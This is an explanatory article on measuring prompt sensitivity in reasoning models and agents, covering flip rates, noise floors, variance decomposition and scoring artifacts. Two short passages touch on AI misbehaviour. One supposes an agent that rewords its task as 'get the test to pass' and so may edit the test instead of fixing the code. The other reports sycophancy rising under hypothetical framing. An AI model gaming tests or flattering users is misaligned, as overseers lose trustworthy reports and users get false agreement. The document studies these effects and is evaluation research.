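# Prompt sensitivity in reasoning models and agents

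## What prompt sensitivity is, and what reasoning models and agents add

Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a language model's answers change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing what it asks. The prompt is the text the model receives, which contains a question, usually some instructions, and sometimes a few solved examples. For example, "How many minutes are there in 3.5 hours?", "3.5 hours is how many minutes?" and "Convert 3.5 hours to minutes" all ask for the same quantity, and the right answer to each is 210. If a model answers 210 to the first two but 230 to the third because it treated 3.5 hours as 3 hours and 50 minutes, its answer depends on the wording.

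Prompt sensitivity matters most for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Each question or task is called an item, and a benchmark often puts all the items of one task into a single template. The resulting score measures how the model performs with that template, and only testing can show whether the score would hold with another, equally reasonable one.

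Most early measurements of prompt sensitivity were of models that answer immediately. Reasoning models write a long intermediate text before answering, and agents work through many steps, calling tools and rereading their own output. The definition of prompt sensitivity applies to both, but the measurements carry over less well.

### Which changes preserve the question

A prompt variant is a rewording or reformatting that leaves the task and its correct answer unchanged. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, test synonyms, altered word order, typing errors, stray spaces and capitals, and paraphrases written by another model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), on the use of language models in psychology, adds punctuation, option labels and response format.

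The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also belongs on the list, as long as one compares the chosen option and not its letter, since reordering may move the right answer from B to D. Option order is easy to overlook. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) found that their prepared copy of TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, had the correct answer in position A for all 500 selected questions, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%.

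Changing the numbers or facts in a question makes it a new item. "How many minutes are there in 4.5 hours?" has a different answer from the original question, and so does the original with a 20-minute break to subtract, so a model should change its answer in both cases.

It is not always clear whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, describe a model that correctly answered "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" but failed when "geographical location" replaced "city". The expected answer was Khartoum both times, but the second question no longer asks for a city, so the paraphrase may be partly responsible for the failure. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, checked thousands of automatically generated paraphrases by hand and rejected about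 10% of them for one benchmark and 16% for another. Including the rejected paraphrases hardly changed their ranking of models.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) use a stricter test in *PSF-Med*, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. They kept a paraphrase only if a second model judged that it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible X-ray. This condition removed 93% of the paraphrases that used negation. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) is stricter still. It allows typos, line breaks and single-word synonyms, but treats a fully rephrased or restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument. Few of the other studies are that strict, so two papers that both report "prompt sensitivity" may have tested very different changes to the prompt.

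### Spread, worst-variant score and flip rate

In a single-shot evaluation the model gives its answer directly, with no intermediate reasoning, and the evaluator scores it once per item. Three measures are usual. Write acc(v) for the share of items that the model answers correctly under variant v. The spread, as Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, define it, is the gap between the best variant and the worst:

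$$\text{spread} = \max_v \text{acc}(v) - \min_v \text{acc}(v)$$

The worst-variant score is the second term on its own:

$$\text{worst} = \min_v \text{acc}(v)$$

The flip rate ignores correctness and looks at the answers themselves. With N items, and with a_i(v) for the answer to item i under variant v, it is the share of items on which at least one variant produces a different answer from the original wording v₀:

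$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(\exists v : a_i(v) \neq a_i(v_0)\right)$$

An invented example with five multiple-choice items and three variants shows how they can differ. Each answer in the table comes from one run, which is one complete execution of the model on one variant of one item.

| Item | Correct option | Variant 1 (original) | Variant 2 | Variant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
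| 1 | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | D | D | D | A |
| 3 | A | A | C | A |
| 4 | C | C | C | C |
| 5 | B | A | B | D |
| Score | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The spread is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the worst-variant score is 0.6. Items 2, 3 and 5 each change at least once from the original, so the flip rate is 3/5 = 0.6, three times the spread. Variants 1 and 2 disagree on two of the five items, but a loss on item 3 cancels a gain on item 5, so their scores are identical and don't show the difference.

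*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separates flips from right to wrong from flips from wrong to right. In the table, the four items that were right under variant 1 give eight comparisons with the other variants, and the answer turns wrong in two of them (25%). The one item that was wrong gives two comparisons, and the answer turns right in one (50%). Sadanandan and Behzadan also computed a symmetric version, the share of all pairs of paraphrases that disagree, to check that the results did not depend on their choice of "original". On 500 questions, it had a correlation of 0.94 with the ordinary flip rate and ranked the models in the same order. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses output consistency, the share of items with the same answer under every template, which is one minus the flip rate.

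All three main measures depend on how many variants a study tests. Adding a variant can widen the spread, lower the worst score or add a flip, but it can never do the reverse. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would raise the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Figures from studies with different numbers of variants are therefore not directly comparable.

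Accuracy also limits the flip rate. Two different answers to a multiple-choice item cannot both be right, so every flipped item includes at least one wrong answer, and a model that is rarely wrong can flip on only a few items. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which reorders the options of multiple-choice questions, gives the maximum flip rate as min(1, K(1 − A)) for K options and accuracy A. For the table's three variants and average accuracy of 11/15, the same reasoning gives a maximum of 0.8.

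A model can have a low flip rate without answering well. Among the medical models that Sadanandan and Behzadan tested, MedGemma-27B had a flip rate of 9.4% on one set of questions, compared with 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. When they replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the larger model still gave the same answer 85% of the time, and the smaller one 66%. The larger model's lower flip rate probably came partly from relying less on the image.

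### How one format can misstate a score

Sclar and colleagues argued in 2023 against evaluating models with a single prompt format. They used a small grammar to generate equivalent layouts of a prompt, changing only separators, spacing, capitals and list numbering, and sampled ten layouts for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median spread in accuracy across layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. On one task with four possible labels, dropping the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 0.043, well below the roughly 0.25 expected from random guessing, to 0.826.

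The prompt's format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format about 14% of the time. Sensitivity to format persisted with larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning (further training on following instructions). Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting a range of scores across plausible formats.

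Mizrahi and colleagues followed in 2024 by paraphrasing whole instructions instead of changing their formatting. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks with some 5,000 paraphrases, scoring about 6.5 million instances. The model T0pp ranked first on a task under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the score of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46, so it is hard to say which word is better.

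They also argued that the right way to summarize scores depends on what the scores are for. A developer who will fix one prompt in a product can use the best score over all paraphrases, while a claim about a model's general robustness should rest on the average. The two can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B had a best score of 0.74 and an average of 0.17.

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character separating the solved examples in a prompt, trying 30 different symbols. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, the gap between the best and worst separators was 16 to 29 points for four open models, and the choice of separator could put any of the three model families compared in first place. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6 with "@" and 33.0 with "?", a gap of nearly 46 points.

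That last figure depends heavily on two symbols, "?" and ":". Only these took GPT-4o below 60, and without them its spread falls to under 18. The effect also varied by benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the four open models moved by 2 to 10 points. How much of this variation comes from the models is disputed, and *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes part of the measured sensitivity to rigid scoring methods. The three studies show that results from a single format can be badly misleading, but the models they tested are old by 2026 standards, so their numbers are poor estimates for current systems.

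### From prompt and answer to prompt, trace and answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it either takes the most probable one or draws one at random. Single-shot evaluations can avoid the random draw. Sclar and colleagues took most of their results from the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, and Sadanandan and Behzadan set their local models to take the most probable token at every step. A second run on the same prompt should then add little information, and the evaluator can attribute a changed answer to the changed prompt.

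A reasoning model is a model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought, called the trace, before its answer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward, typically for a correct result, more likely. The model writes the trace one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the final answer depends on both the prompt and the trace.

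Ordinary models can also write out their reasoning if the prompt asks for it, with worked examples or a phrase such as "let's think step by step", but an edit that drops the request can switch the reasoning off. Reasoning models are trained to produce a trace, so one normally appears under any wording, though the wording can change its content. Trained and prompted reasoning can also be combined. Manik and Wang gave seven open model configurations plain questions, then step-by-step instructions, then instructions with worked examples, and the ranking of the models changed with the style of prompt.

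For a reasoning model the probability of an answer a to a prompt x is a sum over all the traces r that the model might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

A change of wording can change how likely each trace is, or it can change the answer that the model draws from a given trace. Suppose the model misreads 3.5 hours as three hours fifty minutes in 10% of runs on "How many minutes are there in 3.5 hours?" and in 30% of runs on "Convert 3.5 hours to minutes.", and that its answer always follows the trace. One run on each wording then gives different answers 34% of the time, but two runs on the first wording alone differ 18% of the time. That 18% is the noise floor, which is how often answers differ between repeated runs on an identical prompt. An answer flip is any change in the final answer to an item between two runs, whatever the cause, so a flip rate from single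 runs on each wording mixes the effect of the wording with run-to-run variation. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* gives a real case, in which reordering the options changed a closed model's answer about as often as asking again in the same order.

Some older tools for measuring prompt sensitivity don't work for reasoning models. Liu and Chu measure how much rewording a prompt changes the log probability that the next token is the correct option. In a reasoning model, the next token after the prompt is the start of the reasoning trace, and the answer may come thousands of tokens later.

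Researchers can read a model's reasoning trace for signs of how the prompt's wording affected it. This is reliable only to the extent that the trace is faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that actually determined the answer. Researchers can also experiment on the trace by resampling, which means cutting it at a chosen point and generating many new continuations from there.

An agent adds a loop. It is a language model inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory, and it alternates between writing text and acting: it runs a search or edits a file, receives the result, and continues. ReAct, a method that Su and colleagues describe in passing, established this pattern of interleaved reasoning and action. The full record of a run, with its thoughts, actions, tool results and answer, is the trajectory. If h₀ is the original prompt, then at step k the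 model writes a message m_k after reading the history so far, the tools return a result o_k, and the next step starts from the longer history:

$$h_k = (h_{k-1},\, m_k,\, o_k)$$

The user wrote only h₀. Suppose a user asks an agent to "fix the date module so that its failing test passes". In its first message, the agent may note the goal as "repair the date parsing" or as "get the test to pass". The second wording would also allow it to edit the test instead of the module. The model reads this note alongside the request in later steps. If the harness shortens the history to save space, the note may be all that remains, and the model would then be working from its own wording of the task.

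## Separating the effect of wording from variation between runs

The classical design for measuring prompt sensitivity uses one run per prompt variant. A reasoning model samples a new trace in every run, so this design cannot show whether a changed answer came from the new wording or from sampling.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't separate the effect of wording from variation between runs. Temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours the more probable tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most probable one. Rewording a prompt slightly shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Once this changes which token is most probable at some step, the traces from the two wordings diverge, and each continues from its own text. The evaluator then has one trace for each wording and doesn't know how typical either is. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error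 in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that temperature zero hides a model's uncertainty without removing it, and that over a long chain of thought it can lock in early choices that don't reflect the broader distribution of answers.

A flip at temperature zero can still be a real effect of the wording on that one output, and it matters to someone whose product runs at that setting. But it is weak evidence about how often the model would solve the item under each wording when it samples its traces.

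Runs at temperature zero also differ. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 on several reasoning tasks and found that scores varied about as much between runs at 0 as at 0.7, and in some cases more. A deterministic system would have produced identical scores, so something other than random sampling must differ between runs. Small numerical differences in the provider's hardware and software are a likely cause. Messing cites an earlier finding that such differences alone can produce a standard deviation of up to nine points in accuracy at temperature zero.

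### Item difficulty, wording and run

A better approach is to estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. Let Y be the outcome of one run, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let p_ij be the chance that the model solves item i under variant j. The average of p_ij over the variants is p_i, and the average of p_i over the items is p, the model's overall accuracy.

If the item and the variant are both fixed, Y behaves like a biased coin and has variance p_ij(1 − p_ij). Now let the variant change as well. The law of total variance states that the variance of a mixture of groups equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within the groups. Each variant is a group here, so the outcomes for item i have variance

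$$\text{Var}_j(p_{ij}) + E_j\left[p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})\right]$$

Letting the item change too adds the variance of the item averages, which gives the full split:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_i(p_i)}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{E_i\left[\text{Var}_j(p_{ij})\right]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{E\left[p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})\right]}_{\text{run}}$$

The run term is the noise floor expressed as a variance. Several published analyses use two of the three terms. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates items from runs. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate items from wording and acknowledge that, with a single run, their figure for wording's share of the variance is only an upper bound.

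Take an item that a model solves 70% of the time under every one of ten variants. The p_ij are all 0.7, so the wording has no effect and the wording term is zero. An evaluator who runs each variant once will nevertheless see a mixture of right and wrong answers, typically about seven right and three wrong. The expected variance of those ten outcomes around their own average is

$$0.7 \times 0.3 \times \frac{9}{10} = 0.21 \times \frac{9}{10} = 0.189$$

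The factor 9/10 appears because the evaluator measures the spread around the average of the same ten outcomes, which is slightly closer to them than the true value of 0.7 is. The entire 0.189 comes from sampling the trace, but the classical design counts it as an effect of wording. The flip rate is just as misleading, because the chance that all ten outcomes agree is 0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰, or about 3%, so the item would count as sensitive to wording in about 97% of such studies.

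At temperature zero, each variant in the same example always succeeds or always fails, so every p_ij is 0 or 1 and the run term is zero. If seven of the ten variants succeed, the wording term becomes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The total variance of a right-or-wrong outcome is p(1 − p), so if accuracy stays the same, all the variance that was in the run term moves to the wording term.

Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The total noise in comparisons between models was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. Most of it came from differences between questions at 0.2 and from repeated sampling at 0.8.

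Some studies measure run-to-run variation and prompt variation under different settings, which makes the two hard to compare. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) estimates run-to-run variation from one wording with ten random seeds (numbers that start a random-number generator, so each new seed gives a new draw), and prompt variation from 30 wordings at temperature zero. With a reasoning model, the 30 responses would come from 30 different traces, so their spread would include run-to-run variation too.

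### Correcting for a limited number of runs

Repeated runs on each variant make the correction possible. Suppose an evaluator runs every variant R times and records the share of correct runs, p̂_ij. These observed rates vary across variants even if the true chances don't, because each rate is an average of only R runs. If S_i² is the sample variance of the V observed rates for item i, calculated with the divisor V − 1, its expected value is

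$$E[S_i^2] = \text{Var}_j(p_{ij}) + \frac{1}{R}\, E_j\left[p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})\right]$$

The second term is the part to remove. Its true value is unknown, but the observed rates provide an estimate. On average, p̂(1 − p̂) is too small by a factor of (R − 1)/R, so an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p)/R is p̂(1 − p̂)/(R − 1). The corrected wording variance for item i is therefore

$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{wording},i} = S_i^2 - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \frac{\hat{p}_{ij}(1 - \hat{p}_{ij})}{R - 1}$$

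The correction needs at least two runs per variant. With R = 1 it divides zero by zero, because variation between runs can't be estimated from a single run.

Here is an invented example with four variants and five runs on each. The model solves both items in 14 of the 20 runs.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs out of 5, by variant | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 3, 3 |
| Sample variance of the rates | 0.067 | 0.013 |
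| Average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(R − 1) | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Corrected wording variance | 0.027 | −0.037 |

For item A, run-to-run variation probably accounts for 60% of the apparent wording effect. The remaining variance of 0.027 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points between wordings, though an estimate from 20 runs is very rough. For item B, the estimate is negative because the rates differed less than expected from chance alone. A true variance can't be negative, but evaluators should keep such estimates when averaging over items. Replacing them with zero would remove the downward errors and keep the upward ones, making the model look sensitive to wording when it isn't.

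Flip rates need a similar correction. In the earlier example of the 3.5-hour question, single runs on the two wordings disagreed 34% of the time, compared with a noise floor of 18% on the first wording. It is tempting to subtract and call the remaining 16% the effect of the wording. But the second wording, which the model misread in 30% of runs, has a noise floor of its own, 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, and the right comparison is with the average of the two floors, which is 30%. The excess is only 4%. In general, for two wordings x and x′,

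$$\text{flips between wordings} - \text{average noise floor} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(P(a \mid x) - P(a \mid x')\right)^2$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers a. The right-hand side is zero only when both wordings give every answer with the same probability. A study that measures the noise floor on the original wording alone can therefore overstate the effect of rewording if the new wording makes the model less consistent, or understate it if the new wording makes the model more consistent.

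### How much reasoning models vary between runs

The noise floor on benchmarks commonly used for reasoning models is often large enough to change conclusions.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small open models, most of them reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, on three sets of mathematics problems. They ran each model with 20 seeds and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in accuracy across seeds. Accuracy varied most on two small sets of competition problems, AIME'24 (30 problems) and AMC'23 (40 problems), where one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points and 2.5 points respectively. They recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks of this size.

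These results also allow a rough estimate of the run term. Over ten runs on the 30 problems of AIME'24, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If runs on different problems are independent, the variance of the score between runs is the run term divided by the number of problems, so the run term is about 0.048² × 30 = 0.07. The total variance of single outcomes is 0.287 × 0.713, or about 0.20. About a third of that variance therefore came from differences between sampled reasoning traces, and the rest from differences in difficulty between problems. The calculation has no wording term because every run used the same wording.

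Several published improvements disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests. Open-RS, a group of models made by training the 1.5B model further with reinforcement learning, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some benchmarks. In the new tests, Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME'24, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from.

Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 also shifted average accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, shifted it by up to 8. Higher temperatures generally gave better accuracy but less stable scores, so running a reasoning model at temperature zero may also understate what it can do. The same model's scores differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even after averaging over seeds. Leaving out the model's chat template (the fixed layout that marks who is speaking) lowered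 accuracy, especially for instruction-tuned models.

Some of these differences could be noise. The model S1.1-7B scored 22.2% on AIME'24 with one evaluation framework and 17.7% with another, averaged over three seeds. Its standard deviation between seeds was about 3 points in a separate test, which gives the difference a standard error of about 2.6 points. The 4.5-point gap is less than two standard errors, so three seeds are too few to establish that the framework caused it.

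ReasonBENCH studies how much results vary between runs. Potatmitis and colleagues ran each configuration 30 times on six tasks, including mathematics, programming and multi-step questions. They compared 12 models using direct prompts, and ten reasoning strategies, such as chain of thought and tree search, on a single model. On one question-answering task, the best model beat its nearest competitor in 88% of paired runs. The best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77%, so running each of the two strategies once would have produced a tie or the wrong ranking almost a quarter of the time.

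They also split the variance of the scores into benchmark, system, item and other components. Repeat effects, which are shifts that affect all the items in a run together, accounted for only 1.2% of the variance among strategies and 0.6% among models. These figures leave out the more usual case, in which a model gets one item right and another wrong by chance. That variation falls into the unexplained remainder, which was 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models, close to the third estimated above for AIME'24.

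Potatmitis and colleagues found that improving the instructions and the software that extracts the answer raised average scores without making them more stable. The first version of their paper, which used ten runs per configuration, also claimed that variance fell, but its numbers fit the later conclusion better. With direct prompting, the average score rose from 3.0 to 31.3, while the margin of error only went from 0.8 to 0.7. Rewording a prompt can therefore change accuracy greatly and barely affect the variation between runs, which is another reason to measure both.

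### Studies that reword prompts and repeat the runs

Few studies vary the wording and also repeat each variant. *From Canonical to Complex* (Geißler, Bien and colleagues, 2025) did both, using 33 multiple-choice questions from an undergraduate thermodynamics benchmark. It tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, with 17 prompts, running each three times at a temperature of 0.7. The prompts included a bare request for the answer, instructions to reason step by step or eliminate options, and emotional appeals.

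In Geißler and colleagues' experiment, accuracy varied between runs of the same prompt with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the average of three runs had a standard error of about 0.03. The averages for the 17 prompts ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, a gap of 0.18. If the prompts were equivalent and the errors normally distributed, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.10 between the best and worst averages. The observed gap is well above that, so the prompts probably did matter, though by less than the full range suggests. Geißler and colleagues also concluded that the prompts had a real effect, but they compared the range with 0.03, which overstates the evidence because the best and worst of 17 noisy averages will be far apart even if the prompts are equivalent. Some of the prompts also asked for reasoning and others suppressed it, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

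In a second experiment, Geißler and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and made the questions harder to read. They used ten runs per condition, which reduced the standard error to about 0.015. Moderately unclear phrasing lowered accuracy from 0.52 to 0.40, a fall of more than five standard errors of the difference. Moderate spelling and punctuation errors had no effect, while severe ones lowered accuracy to 0.41. Severely distorted terminology lowered it only to 0.49, a drop that could easily be chance. In at least one question, the distortion also changed the physics. A statement that the total change in Gibbs free energy is negative became "the energy change overall is negative for everything", so part of the measured loss may come from questions that no longer had the same answer.

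An exploratory five-day project in 2026 applied the idea to 14 models and three alignment evaluations, which tested for honesty, attempts to persuade, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Another model generated 26 variations of each original prompt, with changes ranging from typos and formatting to tone and framing. To measure the noise floor, the project ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

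The results were largely inconclusive. More capable models were not consistently less sensitive to wording, and deeper changes to the prompt did not consistently have larger effects than superficial ones. For nearly all the models, responses on the sycophancy test varied more when the prompt changed than when it was repeated, but the pattern was less clear on the other two tests. Presenting a request as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, mostly in less capable models, though it is debatable whether a hypothetical request is still the same request.

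Much of the uncertainty comes from the design. For a yes-or-no score near one half, the difference between a rate from 20 runs and a rate from four runs has a standard error of about 27 points, so a single variation would have to move the rate by more than 50 points to stand out on one prompt. Averaging over prompts and models helps, but each evaluation had only two or three original prompts, and many scores were already close to 0 or 1, which left them little room to move in one direction. The project is therefore weak evidence both for and against prompt sensitivity in alignment evaluations. The 20 repeats of the original prompt are still useful, because without them the scattered results could easily have been mistaken for 26 separate effects of wording.

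### Dividing a fixed budget

Runs of reasoning models are expensive, so an evaluator usually has to choose between more items, more variants and more runs. Messing gives a general formula for the uncertainty of an average score. For a single model at a fixed temperature and with an answer key, it reduces in essence to

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item} \times \text{wording}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}$$

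for N items, V variants and R runs of each variant. The formula divides the wording term from earlier into two parts. The part σ²_wording covers templates that make every item easier or harder by the same amount, and σ²_item×wording covers variants that help on some items and hurt on others. Only V reduces the shared part. An evaluator who uses one template will keep its error no matter how many items the benchmark has.

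The table below compares four ways to allocate 3,000 runs. The comparison uses variances of 0.14 for items, 0.001 for the shared wording effect, 0.01 for the combination of item and wording, and 0.07 for runs. The item and run values are close to those estimated for AIME'24, and the wording values are invented.

| Items | Variants | Runs per variant | Standard error of the score | What the design can show |
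|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 points | The score on one wording |
| 300 | 10 | 1 | 2.4 points | The average score over wordings, with wording and run effects mixed |
| 300 | 1 | 10 | 3.9 points | The noise floor on one wording |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 3.9 points | Separate estimates of item, wording and run effects |

An evaluator using 3,000 items and one wording would normally report a standard error of 0.9 points, because the effect the wording has across all items can't be detected from a single wording. Ten variants with one run each give the best estimate of the average score, but the evaluator can't tell from them whether the model is sensitive to wording. Measuring that sensitivity separately makes the estimate of the average score less precise.

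Messing tested this kind of planning on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. A pilot of 30 items showed that differences between items caused most of the variance, so the plan used all the available items before adding prompt variants. At larger budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with using a single prompt. Spending the budget on three runs of each item under one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from the planned design.

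*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for programming. With 16 models, 99 problems and five runs, it estimates that even unlimited repetition would narrow a model's confidence interval by at most 2 to 23%, with a median of 14%, if the goal is to predict performance on new problems. It also gives a formula for the best number of runs per item:

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average run variance}}{\text{item variance}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a new item}}{\text{cost of a run}}}$$

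With the AIME'24 estimates, R* is about 0.7 if a new item costs the same as a run, so one run per item is best. If writing and checking a new item costs 20 times as much as a run, R* rises to about 3. When no new items are available, or the evaluator only cares about the existing ones, item variance no longer contributes to the error and further runs are more valuable.

Wang reaches a seemingly opposite result, that averaging over repeated runs can greatly improve an evaluation, because he compares two models on the same questions. A hard question is usually hard for both models, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out and run-to-run variation becomes the main source of error. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he estimates that the smallest detectable difference falls from 11 points with unpaired comparisons to 8 with paired ones, and to between 2 and 4 with averaging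 over runs as well.

Comparing two wordings on the same items has the same advantage. The variance of the difference in scores is

$$\frac{\text{Var}_i(p_{i1} - p_{i2})}{N} + \frac{E_i\left[p_{i1}(1 - p_{i1}) + p_{i2}(1 - p_{i2})\right]}{NR}$$

and item difficulty does not appear in it. With 300 items and the variances assumed in the table, going from one run to ten reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.3 points to 1.1. For the score on a single wording, the same ten runs reduce the standard error only from 2.7 points to 2.3. Repeated runs are therefore a poor way to improve a leaderboard score but a good way to measure prompt sensitivity.

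Claims about individual items require much more data. Suppose an item's chance of success varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points around 0.7, which is a wording variance of 0.01. With 60 runs of that item, testing 30 variants twice each would estimate the variance with a standard error of about 0.04. Testing six variants ten times each would reduce the standard error to about 0.02, still twice the variance being measured. Averaging over 100 such items with the six-variant design would reduce it to about 0.002. A study of this size can therefore establish that a model is sensitive to wording on a benchmark, but it can't identify which items are responsible.

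## Why scores with and without reasoning are hard to compare

Repeated runs separate the effect of wording from that of sampling, but they don't make a single-shot test comparable with a test of a reasoning model. When a model writes a reasoning trace, the evaluator usually has to change the scoring method, the output limit and the sampling settings. The model also tends to become more accurate, which by itself lowers most measures of prompt sensitivity. Any of these changes could explain a lower flip rate in the reasoning model.

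### Scoring the answer

Many single-shot tests use log-likelihood scoring. For a multiple-choice item, the software reads the probability that the model assigns to each option as the next token and counts the most probable option as the answer, without having the model write one. This takes little compute and always produces an answer, but it works best when the model is about to name an option. One template in *Flaw or Artifact?* requests a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". That reply would naturally start with "I", so a scorer that looked for "A", "B", "C" or "D" as the next token would be comparing four unlikely continuations.

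A reasoning model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, so the evaluator normally lets it finish and then extracts the answer from the text. Extraction introduces errors. Suppose a model solves the problem in 80% of runs under every wording, but the extraction program finds the answer in 95% of responses to one wording and 70% of responses to another. The scores are 76% and 56%, a spread of 20 points, even though the wording didn't affect how often the model solved the problem.

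*Flaw or Artifact?* tests how much of the measured prompt sensitivity comes from scoring. It covers seven non-reasoning models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. The models always chose the most probable next token. Conventional scoring used option probabilities on three multiple-choice benchmarks and text-matching rules on two open-ended ones. For comparison, a second model judged whether each written answer matched the reference.

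On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B scored from 25% to 90% by log-likelihood, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so the correct figure is probably 1.7.) The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with its average correlation between pairs of templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

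Rules can work as well as a judge if they accept a right answer in any form. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the scoring program could match equivalent expressions written differently, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. Judges can also add variation to the scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged its answers and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own.

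These results are good evidence that rigid scoring can produce very large spreads, including some like those Sclar and colleagues found using option probabilities, but weaker evidence that little real sensitivity remains without it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation for the four open models was only 0.50 when the judge scored the answers. It was 0.90 for all seven models, probably because the three commercial ones were far enough ahead to keep their places in the ranking.

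Human annotators also graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness changed between templates on 27% of the questions overall and on 48% of those from GPQA Diamond. More than a quarter is a large share for a model that isn't sampling its answers, although *Flaw or Artifact?* presents the other 73% as a sign of stability. The average scores were steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Rigid scoring therefore explains much of the spread in average accuracy, but less of the change on individual questions.

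When scoring moved from option probabilities to a judge, the models also began writing out answers and could explain them first. The GPQA Diamond judge was instructed to ignore explanations, so some responses presumably contained them. Part of the added stability may therefore have come from written reasoning rather than better scoring. Conversely, anyone who compares an old log-likelihood spread with a reasoning model's judged spread may credit reasoning with an improvement that came from the scoring.

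### Turning thinking off

Some models have a setting that turns the reasoning trace on or off, so an evaluator can compare the two conditions using the same model, questions and scoring. However, the model may still reason in its visible answer when the setting is off.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models with such a setting, including three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4. They used six modes:

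| Mode | Thinking setting | What the evaluator adds |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | On | Nothing |
| Thinking off | Off | Nothing |
| Step by step | Off | An instruction to think step by step |
| Soft | Off | An instruction to give at most a very short lead-in and no explanation |
| Strict | Off | An instruction to give the answer directly without any reasoning |
| Prefix | Off | The opening words of the reply, "The answer is", which the model must continue |

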